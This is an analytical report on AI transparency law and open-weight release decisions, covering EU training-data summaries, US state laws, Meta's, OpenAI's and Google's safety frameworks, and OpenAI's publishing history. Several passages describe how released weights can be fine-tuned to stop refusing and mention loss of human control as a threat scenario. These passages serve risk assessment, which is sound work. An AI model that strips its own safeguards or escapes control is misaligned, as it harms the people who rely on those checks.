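| Illegal content | How the provider avoids or removes it | Filters that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers | Safety filters, which may cover child sexual abuse material |

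Some of these disclosures are useful. A ChatGPT user learns that OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out, and a website owner learns which crawler to block. The synthetic-data field could also help with disputes over distillation. A company that trains its model on Claude's outputs has to name Claude there, and if it answered falsely, it would break European law as well as Anthropic's terms of service.

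Other answers are confusing. Providers must tick yes or no to show whether they have licensed data commercially from rights holders, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", ticked it, and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives. It ticked "no" for training on interactions with the model and "yes" for training on interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT. It probably ticked "no" because nobody outside OpenAI had yet used Astra, but a reader who stops there will wrongly conclude that the model wasn't trained on users' chats. The crawling dates start more than two years before OpenAI existed, which the company doesn't explain.

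### What stays hidden

The Commission doesn't require providers to give the proportions of their data or list individual works. Providers only have to confirm that they have licensed data and state its type, because the Commission reasoned that rights holders already know about their own contracts. Providers can describe a private dataset in general terms if its use isn't publicly known.

Developers disclose only slightly more about the size of their training data. They report the amount of text in one of three bands, the top one starting at 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, a blogger who compares the summaries, notes that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with three billion parameters all fall into the top band. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for choosing these bands after the organisation had proposed precise figures.

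The European rule requires a provider to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used for training. In the Llama 1 paper, Meta reported that its two book collections took up 85 of about 4,750 gigabytes, or 1.8%. But books made up 4.5% of the text processed in training, because Meta went through them more than twice. Under the rule, Meta could have described the books in general terms without naming Books3, the collection that led authors to sue.

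The Commission did not leave website names to the provider's discretion. The form requires a list of the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, or for small companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. OpenAI and Google each wrote a sentence about kinds of website instead. Both answers seem to fall short. Although the companies might cite a passage in the Commission's notice that calls for a "summarised narrative form", the form gives "example.com" as a model answer and suggests attaching the list as a file. Trade secrecy is a poor excuse, because the Commission weighed it when deciding what to require.

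A publisher whose site isn't listed can ask the provider whether it used the site, but the provider doesn't have to answer. The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the form properly, but it won't check for individual works. Copyright owners have to go to court or mediation themselves.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that such rules often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The European summaries support this criticism, although they would be much more useful if providers just completed the domain field properly.

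### Who has filed a summary?

For months, the best-known companies published no summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five documents to assess in January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Hugging Face, the Swiss Apertus team, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria had each completed the form. The fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, only resembled the form. Instead of stating whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

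Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the websites it crawls. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which edition, though the archive changes with each new crawl. By early December, the lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one.

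The Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find it, understand it and act on it). It scores up to 242 items and gives more weight to the important ones.

| Model | Weights | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Open | A | A+ |
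| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Closed | C+ | C |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Open | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Closed | C | D+ |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Open | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Open | D+ | D+ |

Google got the same grades for its open-weight Gemma as for its closed Gemini, and Meta got the same for Muse Glimmer as for Muse Spark. In these cases, releasing the weights made no difference to how well the company described its data. The grades measure how well a provider completed the form, which is not always the same as how much it revealed. Bria did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires very little information.

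Providers must publish a summary of a new model's training content by the day the model goes on sale in the EU, but several summaries were late. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and dated its summary 2 July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 4.

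The models without a summary include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI released gpt-oss a few days after the duty took effect, and the open-source exemption doesn't cover the summary. The AI Accountability Lab even lists models from IBM and Writer, the two top scorers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The list is preliminary and may be too long, since it includes a Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model that Google says its Gemini 3 Pro summary covers.

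### The Code of Practice and Meta's refusal

Independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice to help providers comply. The EU published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that sign the Code can use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties. The transparency chapter includes a documentation form for regulators and business customers, but signatories don't have to publish the completed form.

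OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it must still show in some other way that it complies with the law. The Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. Signing has not made companies much more open with the public. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored only slightly higher than other companies in the transparency index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

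### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The maximum fine for providers of these models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

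The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One went to some of the most advanced developers and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the office, and required them to supply summaries and explain how they comply with copyright rules.

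The Commission hasn't named the recipients, and a request is not a finding that a company broke the law. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published summaries by then, so the second set of requests presumably went to other companies. This approach makes sense when dozens of companies have filed nothing, but it also lets larger companies see whether a vague summary is enough. A decision on whether providers may leave out domain names would matter more than another 30 summaries like OpenAI's.

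In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That is a serious threat to a company that runs its model on its own servers, but a recall would do little about open weights that people have already downloaded.

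### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that a developer has released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website, covering twelve points. These include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
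- the approximate number and types of data points
- whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed any of it
- when the developer collected the data and first used it, and how it cleaned it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

California's law goes further than the European form in some ways. European providers don't have to say outright whether their data includes copyrighted works, and they have until 2027 to comply for older models. But California has no standard form, no rule about domain names and no threshold above which a developer must name a dataset. A developer can answer most of the points in a sentence each. The law also sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices. It does not exempt open-weight models.

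xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that forced disclosure would destroy the value of its trade secrets, which would amount to taking its property without compensation, and that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, largely because xAI had not identified specific secrets that the disclosure would expose. This was a preliminary ruling, so it didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

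xAI's European filings make its fears harder to credit. It has since published a summary for Grok 4.5 on the EU form, which the AI Accountability Lab graded C for both transparency and usefulness. If xAI can describe its data to Europeans in general terms without giving away its methods, it can presumably do the same for Californians. Its argument would be stronger against a law that required a complete list of sources.

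### State laws on safety

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks and doesn't require developers to disclose training data. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and respond to these risks and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

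Companies can black out trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, which doesn't publish the individual reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have made it similar to California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

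Both laws apply to open-weight developers that meet the thresholds. Such a developer has to explain its safety decision, but neither state has to approve it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order couldn't overturn these laws by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### Federal policy on open weights

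Federal policy has moved from studying open weights to promoting them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It also commissioned a study of open weights, which in July 2024 found insufficient evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found voluntary federal guidelines that could apply to open-weight models but no enforceable framework.

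A separate rule from Biden's last days in office would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Two months later, the administration said in its AI Action Plan that the government should encourage open-source and open-weight models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology rather than Chinese models.

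The government's decision in August 2026 to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests fits this policy, though the report of it comes from two unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Testing might have delayed American releases while Chinese competitors published theirs without waiting, and a government that wants more open models may not want to make publishing one more work. The decision is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a developer can't fix every copy of an open model after release, so testing beforehand is more important than it is for a closed model.

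## How does a company decide whether to release weights?

The law mostly lets developers decide whether to publish weights, so a company's own rules matter more. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, 7 April 2026) is a useful example because Meta releases both closed and open-weight models. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) confirms that the same standards apply to both.

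### One decision, from plan to sign-off

Suppose Meta has nearly finished training a model that is very good at writing code, and wants to publish the weights. Staff must first check whether the framework covers the model. It does if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, or if the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones elsewhere. It also does if the model is likely to match one that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. A small model such as Muse Glimmer probably meets none of these criteria.

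Meta's staff then record the planned form of release: internal use, access for vetted outsiders, a trial with a small share of users, a closed release in Meta's products, or an open release of the weights. They also choose comparable models, from Meta and other companies, to test alongside the new one.

The threat scenarios come next. They describe how a model could help cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or loss of human control over AI. For a coding model, the relevant scenarios include breaking into a company's network and finding software flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. Meta includes an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. This test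 resembles marginal risk, but it uses a world without such AI as the baseline, so the baseline doesn't move each time somebody releases a slightly better model.

Meta usually tests a version of the model without safeguards, to see how much harm it could do if they failed. For hacking, testers begin with simple exercises on a single target and give the model ten tries at each. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. This test is sensitive because, if the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on only 13% of them has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

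Meta provisionally rates a model as high-risk if it reaches 75% in any category, and won't release it in the planned form until Meta has run harder tests. The model keeps that rating if, for example, it gets through a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, or produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. Claude Mythos Preview would very probably have reached the high-risk level.

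| Level | When a model reaches it | Version 1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It has relevant abilities but couldn't substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deploying it would uniquely enable one and safeguards can't remove the risk | Stop | Develop only if the risk is "within acceptable levels"; deploy once it is moderate or lower |

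The second column gives the current definitions. The main test in Version 1 was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which few models would do on their own. Meta now considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one, so a model can more easily count as dangerous. But Meta has also replaced "stop" and "do not release" with conditions for going ahead, so much more now depends on the evidence that the safeguards work.

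After adding safeguards, Meta assesses the remaining risk. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can then ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the release.

Meta also promises a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed, with the test results and the reasons for the decision. This is an improvement, since Özcan and colleagues had complained that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing any assessment against its own framework, and that the framework didn't require one.

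If Meta later releases the weights of a closed model, as it did with a version of Muse Spark in October 2026, it has to update the report "promptly", but it can publish the update after the weights. An outsider who finds a mistake in the report a week after an open release can only warn people.

### Why a safeguard may not count for a download

Users can run a downloaded model without the filters, identity checks and monitoring on the company's servers, and they can train it to stop refusing requests. Meta therefore assumes that an attacker can only write clever prompts for a closed model but can also further train an open-weight one. Before an open release, Meta's testers must give the model extra training in the relevant dangerous field to estimate the most an attacker could do with it.

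For a model it rates as high-risk in biology, Meta gives an example pass mark of at least 80% safe answers on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around the refusals. If the model ran on Meta's servers, it would also have filters and monitoring. The same scores give very little assurance about a model released for download, because it would run without Meta's filters and monitoring.

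Read strictly, the framework should rule out open weights for almost any high-risk model. The exceptions would be a model that had never learned the dangerous material or one whose safeguards could survive retraining, and no developer has shown that it can reliably produce either kind of frontier model. Meta doesn't draw this conclusion. Tse and colleagues come close to it, warning that the usual tests can overstate how durable safety training is.

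For hacking risks, Meta mentions that it could also give the model to defenders first, such as large software companies and widely used open-source projects. Access would be restricted at that stage, and a downloadable release might follow.

### Where Meta leaves itself room

Meta defines "substantially contribute" as "a material factor" in an outcome and gives no numerical threshold. It has no fixed set of tests, and it presents most of its pass marks as examples it may revise. Some of this is reasonable, because tests go out of date quickly and a developer that had to keep using an old one would learn little from it.

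Other clauses are harder to defend. At the critical level, Meta promises to protect the weights from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". It doesn't define the "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk at which it would continue developing such a model. Meta also says it will consider a model's benefits alongside its risks, but gives no rule for weighing them, so an executive could use the text to justify either releasing or withholding a borderline model.

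One clause, which is particularly important for open weights, lets Meta consider how much money, computing power, laboratory space or restricted material an attacker would need. Meta could therefore argue that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is safer to publish because few criminals can afford to retrain it. This is partly true, but once one group has paid for the retraining, others can download the result.

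### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI had to make this decision in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Under its safety rules, the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a model that reached the "High" level needed strong safeguards before release. In biology, a model reached that level if it gave a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. As with Meta's "net new" test, this baseline stays the same as other companies release models.

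The larger model, as OpenAI had built it, didn't reach the High level. But anyone can retrain a model once its weights are released, so OpenAI also asked whether an attacker could raise it to that level, and whether releasing it would give the public much more biological ability than existing open models did.

Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Playing the part of a skilled, well-funded attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing. They then used reinforcement learning to train it further in biology, where it practised relevant tasks with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it practised capture-the-flag hacking competitions. They compared the retrained models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

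In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. However, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The retrained model also scored below o3 in cybersecurity.

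OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. First, it had already judged o3 to be below High, and gpt-oss was weaker than o3 even after hostile training, so it should be below High too. Second, other open models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, but concluded that the increase wouldn't be substantial. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, agreed that the model hadn't reached High.

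OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures and a new test on the same subject. The reviewers commented on the method, but OpenAI decided whether to release.

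The gpt-oss study was a serious attempt to answer the right question, and testing only the finished model would have revealed much less about the risk. But the first part of its argument depends on the judgement that o3 was below High. When several models score close to human experts, the test may also be too easy to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. The second part compares gpt-oss with other open models, so the next developer can use the same argument with gpt-oss as part of the baseline. The study also estimated what an attacker could do in the summer of 2025, but training methods and the tools that people connect to models will improve while the weights stay the same.

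OpenAI's 2025 rules also allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm that the overall risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition makes little sense for open weights, because users can remove both companies' safeguards.

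### Google treats exposed weights as a security problem

Google's Frontier Safety Framework covers the release of weights for download in much less detail. In the September 2025 version, Google sets "critical capability levels" for its models, such as the ability to give significant help with a mass-casualty biological attack. When a model reaches one, Google recommends a level of protection against theft of the weights, because anyone who obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards.

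Google's framework implies that the company shouldn't release the weights of a model that has reached a critical level, because publishing them would be inconsistent with guarding them against theft. This is an inference, and Google doesn't set out separate steps for an open release as Meta does. The framework gives outsiders little idea of how Google decides whether to release models below those levels, where the Gemma family is presumably meant to fall.

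| Company | What it assumes about a downloaded model | What stands in the way of an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Attackers will train it further | A high or critical rating that safeguards can't bring down to moderate |
| OpenAI (2025) | A skilled, well-funded attacker will train it further | Reaching High after hostile training |
| Google (2025) | Whoever holds the weights may remove the safeguards | Reaching a critical level, by implication |

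### Proposals from 2026

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that the tests used for these decisions can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can add safeguards later, which a developer can't do after releasing the weights.

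Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered release that would address this by requiring the developer to justify each step towards openness with evidence, whatever the company's general views on openness. Meta's framework takes almost the opposite approach, since a model that passes the first tests needs no safeguards against these catastrophes. The weakness of tiered release is that if no test can show that a model is safe, somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

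In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before they run any tests. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register the plan of a trial in advance, which makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results.

Zhang's scheme would make results much easier to interpret. A finding that a model "gives little help with biology" could mean little help to a student with a laptop and a weekend, or to a trained group with a laboratory and two years. Meta already separates attackers with low or moderate skill from well-resourced experts, but it doesn't state how much time or money each has, as the scheme would require. If Meta then released a model's weights because attackers couldn't afford to retrain it, readers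 could see what budget it had assumed.

For open weights, a profile of a beginner would also have to include the altered models that experts had published.

Tse and colleagues, some of them at Z.ai, published the most complete proposal in November. They argue that an open-weight model should trigger precautions at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They assess the risk by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do after hostile training, then weigh that risk against society's capacity to withstand the harm. For instance, a country that checks orders for synthetic DNA can tolerate a model that knows more about viruses.

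Developers would have to try the main ways of altering the model, including fine-tuning, editing the weights directly and merging it with other models. They would also let auditors examine the weights. The most demanding tests would apply to a model that surpasses the best closed ones, and much lighter ones to a model well behind them. The result places the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even for versions that others have maliciously altered, and the developer may publish the weights.
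- In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, or gives access only to vetted researchers or for specific purposes. It can sell access through an API while it decides about the weights.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

The yellow zone departs most from a simple choice between publishing and withholding. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026. It first had vetted security partners test the model, then offered broader access and an API, and published the full weights after finishing its evaluations. Staging the release gives defenders some time and lets the developer change its mind. It would be more convincing as a safety measure if Z.ai had said beforehand which results would make it keep the weights closed.

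The proposal leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. Meta likewise considers loss of control about as likely with any form of release. They may be right about how often models escape control, but if a downloaded model did, nobody could shut down all the copies.

The main change for most companies under Tse and colleagues' framework would be counting altered versions of a model as part of what they release. Tse and colleagues admit that many questions remain open, including who is responsible when somebody modifies a model and does harm with it. They also can't make any company adopt the framework.

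### Executives, safety staff or the board?

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer has most of the power, overseeing the whole process and supervising the Director of Alignment and Risk, whose team does the assessments. When Meta published version 2 of its framework, the Chief AI Officer was Alexandr Wang. He also led the division that builds the models, so he was responsible both for producing competitive models and for deciding whether they were safe to release. Employees can report breaches of the framework confidentially, but the reports go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director as well as to an internal governance team.

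In an essay on 10 August 2026 about Meta's approach to AI, Zuckerberg promised a stronger check. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases met them. According to Heath's *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (2026), a new independent committee of the board would do this.

Under Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024), a board committee already oversaw compliance in the development of AI. The board reorganised its committees in 2025, creating one for audit and privacy and another for risk and strategy, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026). It would be new for directors to approve the standards that a model has to meet. Under version 2 of the framework, the managers who run the process also confirm changes to it,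 and the board has only general oversight of compliance.

Approving standards and reviewing releases gives the committee less control than approving each release would. With open weights, it would have to act before the release to affect that model. Heath thinks the real test is whether the committee can stop a release when commercial pressure is greatest. He also notes that Zuckerberg's special voting shares let him effectively choose the board.

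Zuckerberg told Axios that he worries more about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* argues that restricting what people can do with AI leads towards centralisation, and that companies should be extremely careful about such restrictions. Directors who owe Zuckerberg their seats may find it hard to insist on keeping a model closed.

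The same essay proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models to use and review during training. This could add an outside check before an open release, which the government's voluntary tests currently don't provide. But Zuckerberg presents the proposal as a way to find and fix weaknesses in important systems without delaying releases, and he doesn't suggest that officials should be able to block a release.

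There seems to be no public sign yet that Meta has kept its promise about its board. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer on the day Zuckerberg made the promise, so the committee is very unlikely to have approved the criteria for that model. In September he described Meta's use of outside reviewers and said the company had delayed Muse for safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). That shows managers can hold a model back, but not that directors can. The committee may have been working in private. Better evidence of its involvement would be a list of its members, a new version of the framework that gives it a role, or a preparedness report that includes its findings on a release.

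OpenAI has had a similar arrangement for longer. In September 2024 it announced that a safety committee of its board would oversee major releases and could delay one until its concerns were addressed. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the committee can intervene. On paper this is stronger than what Zuckerberg has promised, since the committee can act before the release. For gpt-oss, the published account describes the Advisory Group's conclusion in some detail but gives much less information about what the directors asked or whether they had doubts.

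## What does OpenAI publish?

OpenAI started as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish, and it now sells access to models whose size it won't disclose. It gave reasons for most of the changes in between, usually including safety, but its need for money also grew during those years.

### The founding promise and the 2016 email

In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company "free from financial obligations". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It made no promise to publish data or trained models. Its backers, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years.

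Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, research director Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on AI that improves itself very suddenly. The article's concern, as he summarised it, was that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the technology got closer. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI and didn't require sharing the science, and Musk replied "Yup".

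OpenAI (2024) published this exchange after Musk sued it, but the main text of its post cuts Sutskever's sentence short. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes the rest, in which he called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI had no revenue to protect when he wrote this. It had a practical reason to be open at first, since researchers like to publish, and a safety reason to close later.

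OpenAI said in an early mission statement, written when it had 60 researchers and engineers, that it published at the main machine-learning conferences and released software tools. It promised not to keep information private for private benefit, but expected to eventually keep some technology private for safety reasons.

In 2017, while working on a system that played the video game Dota, OpenAI realized that it would need far more computing power than it had imagined, which it estimated would cost billions of dollars a year. According to OpenAI, the non-profit has raised in total less than $45 million from Musk and somewhat over $90 million from other donors. By late 2017, OpenAI's leaders and Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it.

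In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, and that sharing work on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This prediction fits what it does in 2026 well. But when OpenAI wrote the charter, it also knew that it needed billions from investors, who would probably want something that competitors couldn't simply copy.

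### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It also withheld the training data and training code, but published a paper that gave the model's size and explained how OpenAI had collected the training text from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

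OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters that day, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, only slightly above the August version's 6.72, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

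The delay may not have protected much. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates trained their own copy of the largest model using about $50,000 of cloud computing. Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for the delay. OpenAI had no product in February, and it released the largest model after creating its for-profit company in March and taking $1 billion from Microsoft in July.

With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its main language models but continued to explain how it made them. Its May 2020 paper gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and training mix: about 60% from Common Crawl, 22% from pages linked on Reddit, 8% from each of two book collections and 3% from Wikipedia. OpenAI called the book collections only "Books1" and "Books2" and didn't explain what was in them.

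In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, which it later charged for. It gave three reasons for not releasing the weights: sales would pay for its research, most organisations would struggle to run such a large model, and it could cut off people who misused an API. OpenAI was fairly candid in listing the commercial reason first. The weights also became something it could sell when Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence that September to use GPT-3 in its own products.

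### The GPT-4 report

In March 2023, OpenAI stopped explaining how it made its main models. The GPT-4 report left out details about the "architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar", citing competition and safety as the reasons. On data, it disclosed only that OpenAI had used publicly available material, such as internet data, and material licensed from others.

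OpenAI had a lot to lose commercially by the time it released GPT-4. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier, Microsoft had announced a further investment of billions of dollars that January, and paying subscribers could use GPT-4 from the day of its release. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

The report still contained results from dozens of exams and a long system card on the model's risks. For the system card, more than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful answers from the model. OpenAI also wrote that it planned to give further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of disclosure. It doesn't seem to have published any such advice.

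### Back to open weights, for a while

OpenAI had continued to release the weights of some other kinds of model, such as the speech-recognition system Whisper in 2022. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, a Reddit user asked Altman about publishing weights. He replied that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not all his colleagues agreed and the issue wasn't the company's highest priority. He also expected OpenAI's lead over its competitors to be smaller than before.

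OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, including OpenAI's worst-case study of hostile retraining. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active at a time, and fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller has 21 billion parameters, 3.6 billion of them active at a time, and runs in 16 gigabytes. Both have an Apache 2.0 licence and a short usage policy, and both show their full reasoning.

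OpenAI did not publish the training data, the training code or the details of its reinforcement learning for the GPT OSS models, although Hugging Face called them open source in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). OpenAI described the data as trillions of tokens of mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

Even so, OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss than about its closed models. For example, it reported that training the larger version took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s. At the chip's peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is at most 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so a reader can work out that the model is below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk.

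OpenAI gave away gpt-oss, which free competing models could nearly match. Two days later, it released GPT-5, a more capable model that those competitors couldn't match, as a closed, paid product.

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that check text against a written policy. It doesn't seem to have released a general-purpose successor since. In early November 2026, the five newest entries on a list of OpenAI releases were an image generator and closed GPT-6 models. The company still supports open weights in principle. In July 2026 it joined Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Meta and others in signing an open letter in favour of them, according to Sina's *OpenAI加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至35家* (2026). The letter was about open-weight models in general, so OpenAI could sign it and still keep its own best models closed.

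### What a reader learns about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI publishes more about its flagship models in their system cards than anywhere else. The table combines the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) with the company's other publications.

| Subject | What OpenAI has published | What a reader still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One named dataset, kinds of source, size bands, latest collection date | Websites, proportions, exact size |
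| Size | Nothing | Total and active parameters |
| Computing power | More than 100,000 chips at one site | Length of the training run, total operations |
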